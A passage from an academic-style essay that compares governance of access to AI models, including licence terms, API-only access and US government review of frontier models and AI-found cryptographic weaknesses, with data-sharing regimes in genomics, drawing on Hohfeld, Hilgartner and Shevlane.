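| The cryptographic weaknesses | Anyone can know that they exist and follow the official advice | The companies withhold the methods and the exact dates of discovery. | The companies, in consultation with the US government |

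Some developers of downloadable models ask for more than a copyright notice. Meta's 2025 licence for its Llama 4 models bans a list of harmful uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. The licence gives users duties and Meta rights, but Meta cannot see what people do with a copy on their own computers, and somebody planning a crime is unlikely to be deterred by a licence. Hohfeld's scheme is of limited help here because it identifies who has a claim but not whether anyone can enforce it, so Shevlane's basis for control is a useful addition.

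Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, which Anthropic shares on two sets of terms. Hilgartner's concept of selective revelation describes this better than a scale from open to secret. Anthropic also needs the courts much less than Meta does, because it runs the model itself and can refuse a request or close an account.

Anthropic does not fully control these terms. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, mentions that the company had pulled earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives. According to VandeHei, the US National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". A customer's access thus depends on Anthropic, and Anthropic's freedom to sell depends on officials who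 apply criteria that outsiders cannot see. Without the kind of access that Hilgartner had to genome scientists, outsiders cannot say with much confidence which entitlements the companies have kept.

The cryptography findings raise the same difficulty. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them had done so. In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies do not mention a pause, and they cite cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two days later Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, relayed a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused the work.

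A request creates no duty in Hohfeld's sense, so the companies were still formally free to carry on. In practice, a company that needs the same government's goodwill for its next model may find it hard to refuse. The NSA is also considering formal rules. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* lists security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limits on how far commercial AI users can search for weaknesses, and Constantin adds that the agency could see findings first. Such rules would replace a request with duties and make a researcher's access to certain mathematics depend on the state's opinion of them.

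The people who found the weaknesses are employees, which gives their companies power over them that universities rarely have over professors. One of Shevlane's interviewees imagined a laboratory telling a researcher, "I'm paying you $200,000 a year, this is the least you can do". But managers want to keep good researchers happy, so researchers have some influence over the terms. Readers have almost no influence, since they have no right to a method that a company withholds.

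Hilgartner's worry about credibility applies here. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that people come to trust cryptographic systems after repeated attempts to break them fail. But without the methods, outside cryptographers cannot repeat these particular attempts and must take the companies' and the government's word that the public faces no immediate threat. Withholding the methods may well be right, because attackers could use them too. Independent cryptographers with confidential access could check the claims, which would address part of Hilgartner's concern without publishing the methods.

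Shevlane's argument about neglected risks may also apply to the state. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption crisis. Its code-breakers are well placed to notice threats to encryption, but may be less able to spot threats to, say, elections or jobs. However, encryption may have been the most urgent problem, and one episode is not enough to show whether the argument applies to the state.

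### Differences from genomics

Public funders could make genome centres release data because they paid for the work. Shevlane notes that OpenAI had no obligation comparable to the 24-hour rule of the Bermuda Principles. AI companies depend on investors and customers, so nobody could impose a similar rule on the leading ones by threatening to withhold grants. A government could do it by law, but in 2026 the US government has mostly used its influence to limit what is released.

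The two fields also share different things. A biologist who downloaded a DNA sequence usually had years of laboratory work ahead before anyone could make a drug from it, whereas a trained model is ready to use once somebody has the computers to run it. Shevlane writes that AI systems have spread around the world with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because scientists treated them as knowledge when they were also machines. But a company can let people use a model without giving them a copy. Celera's weekly download limit was a crude attempt at something similar, though subscribers kept the sequences they downloaded.

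Most genome disputes were about credit, between people who knew one another and would meet again. Editors and citations gave data producers some protection. Misuse of AI mainly harms people outside the regime, such as patients at a hospital whose computers stop working after a cyberattack. They cannot bargain over the terms in advance, and citations do not protect them. The attacker has no scientific reputation to lose, so the courtesy that the Fort Lauderdale meeting asked of data users would be a very weak protection against misuse.

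The state was involved in genomics from the start, through funding and the patent system. Shevlane, who interviewed AI researchers between 2019 and 2021, concluded that governments had not yet stepped in to govern the spread of AI. That was reasonable then, but it no longer fits the United States. His framework can accommodate the change without much trouble, since a government's power over companies is another basis for control. But he described a field whose research groups owe one another almost nothing, and that description now needs an exception for the few companies that answer to the same officials.

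Hilgartner's account of GenBank implies three conditions for a new regime, which fit AI unevenly. Social or technological change did create openings. Large models became too expensive for most universities to copy, which made API access workable, and a jump in hacking ability prompted the restrictions on Mythos. Somebody also had power over incentives, usually an employer or the owner of the weights.

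A willing culture matters less for AI than it did for GenBank, because Hilgartner was explaining how scientists build a shared resource, while most of the AI arrangements restrict access to one. A company that holds the only copy of a model can limit access without anyone else's consent, even in a field that expects researchers to share. Conference organisers do need consent, and although they could have rejected large numbers of risky papers, researchers saw rejecting a paper for its risks as very harsh, so the organisers asked for revisions in all but extreme cases.
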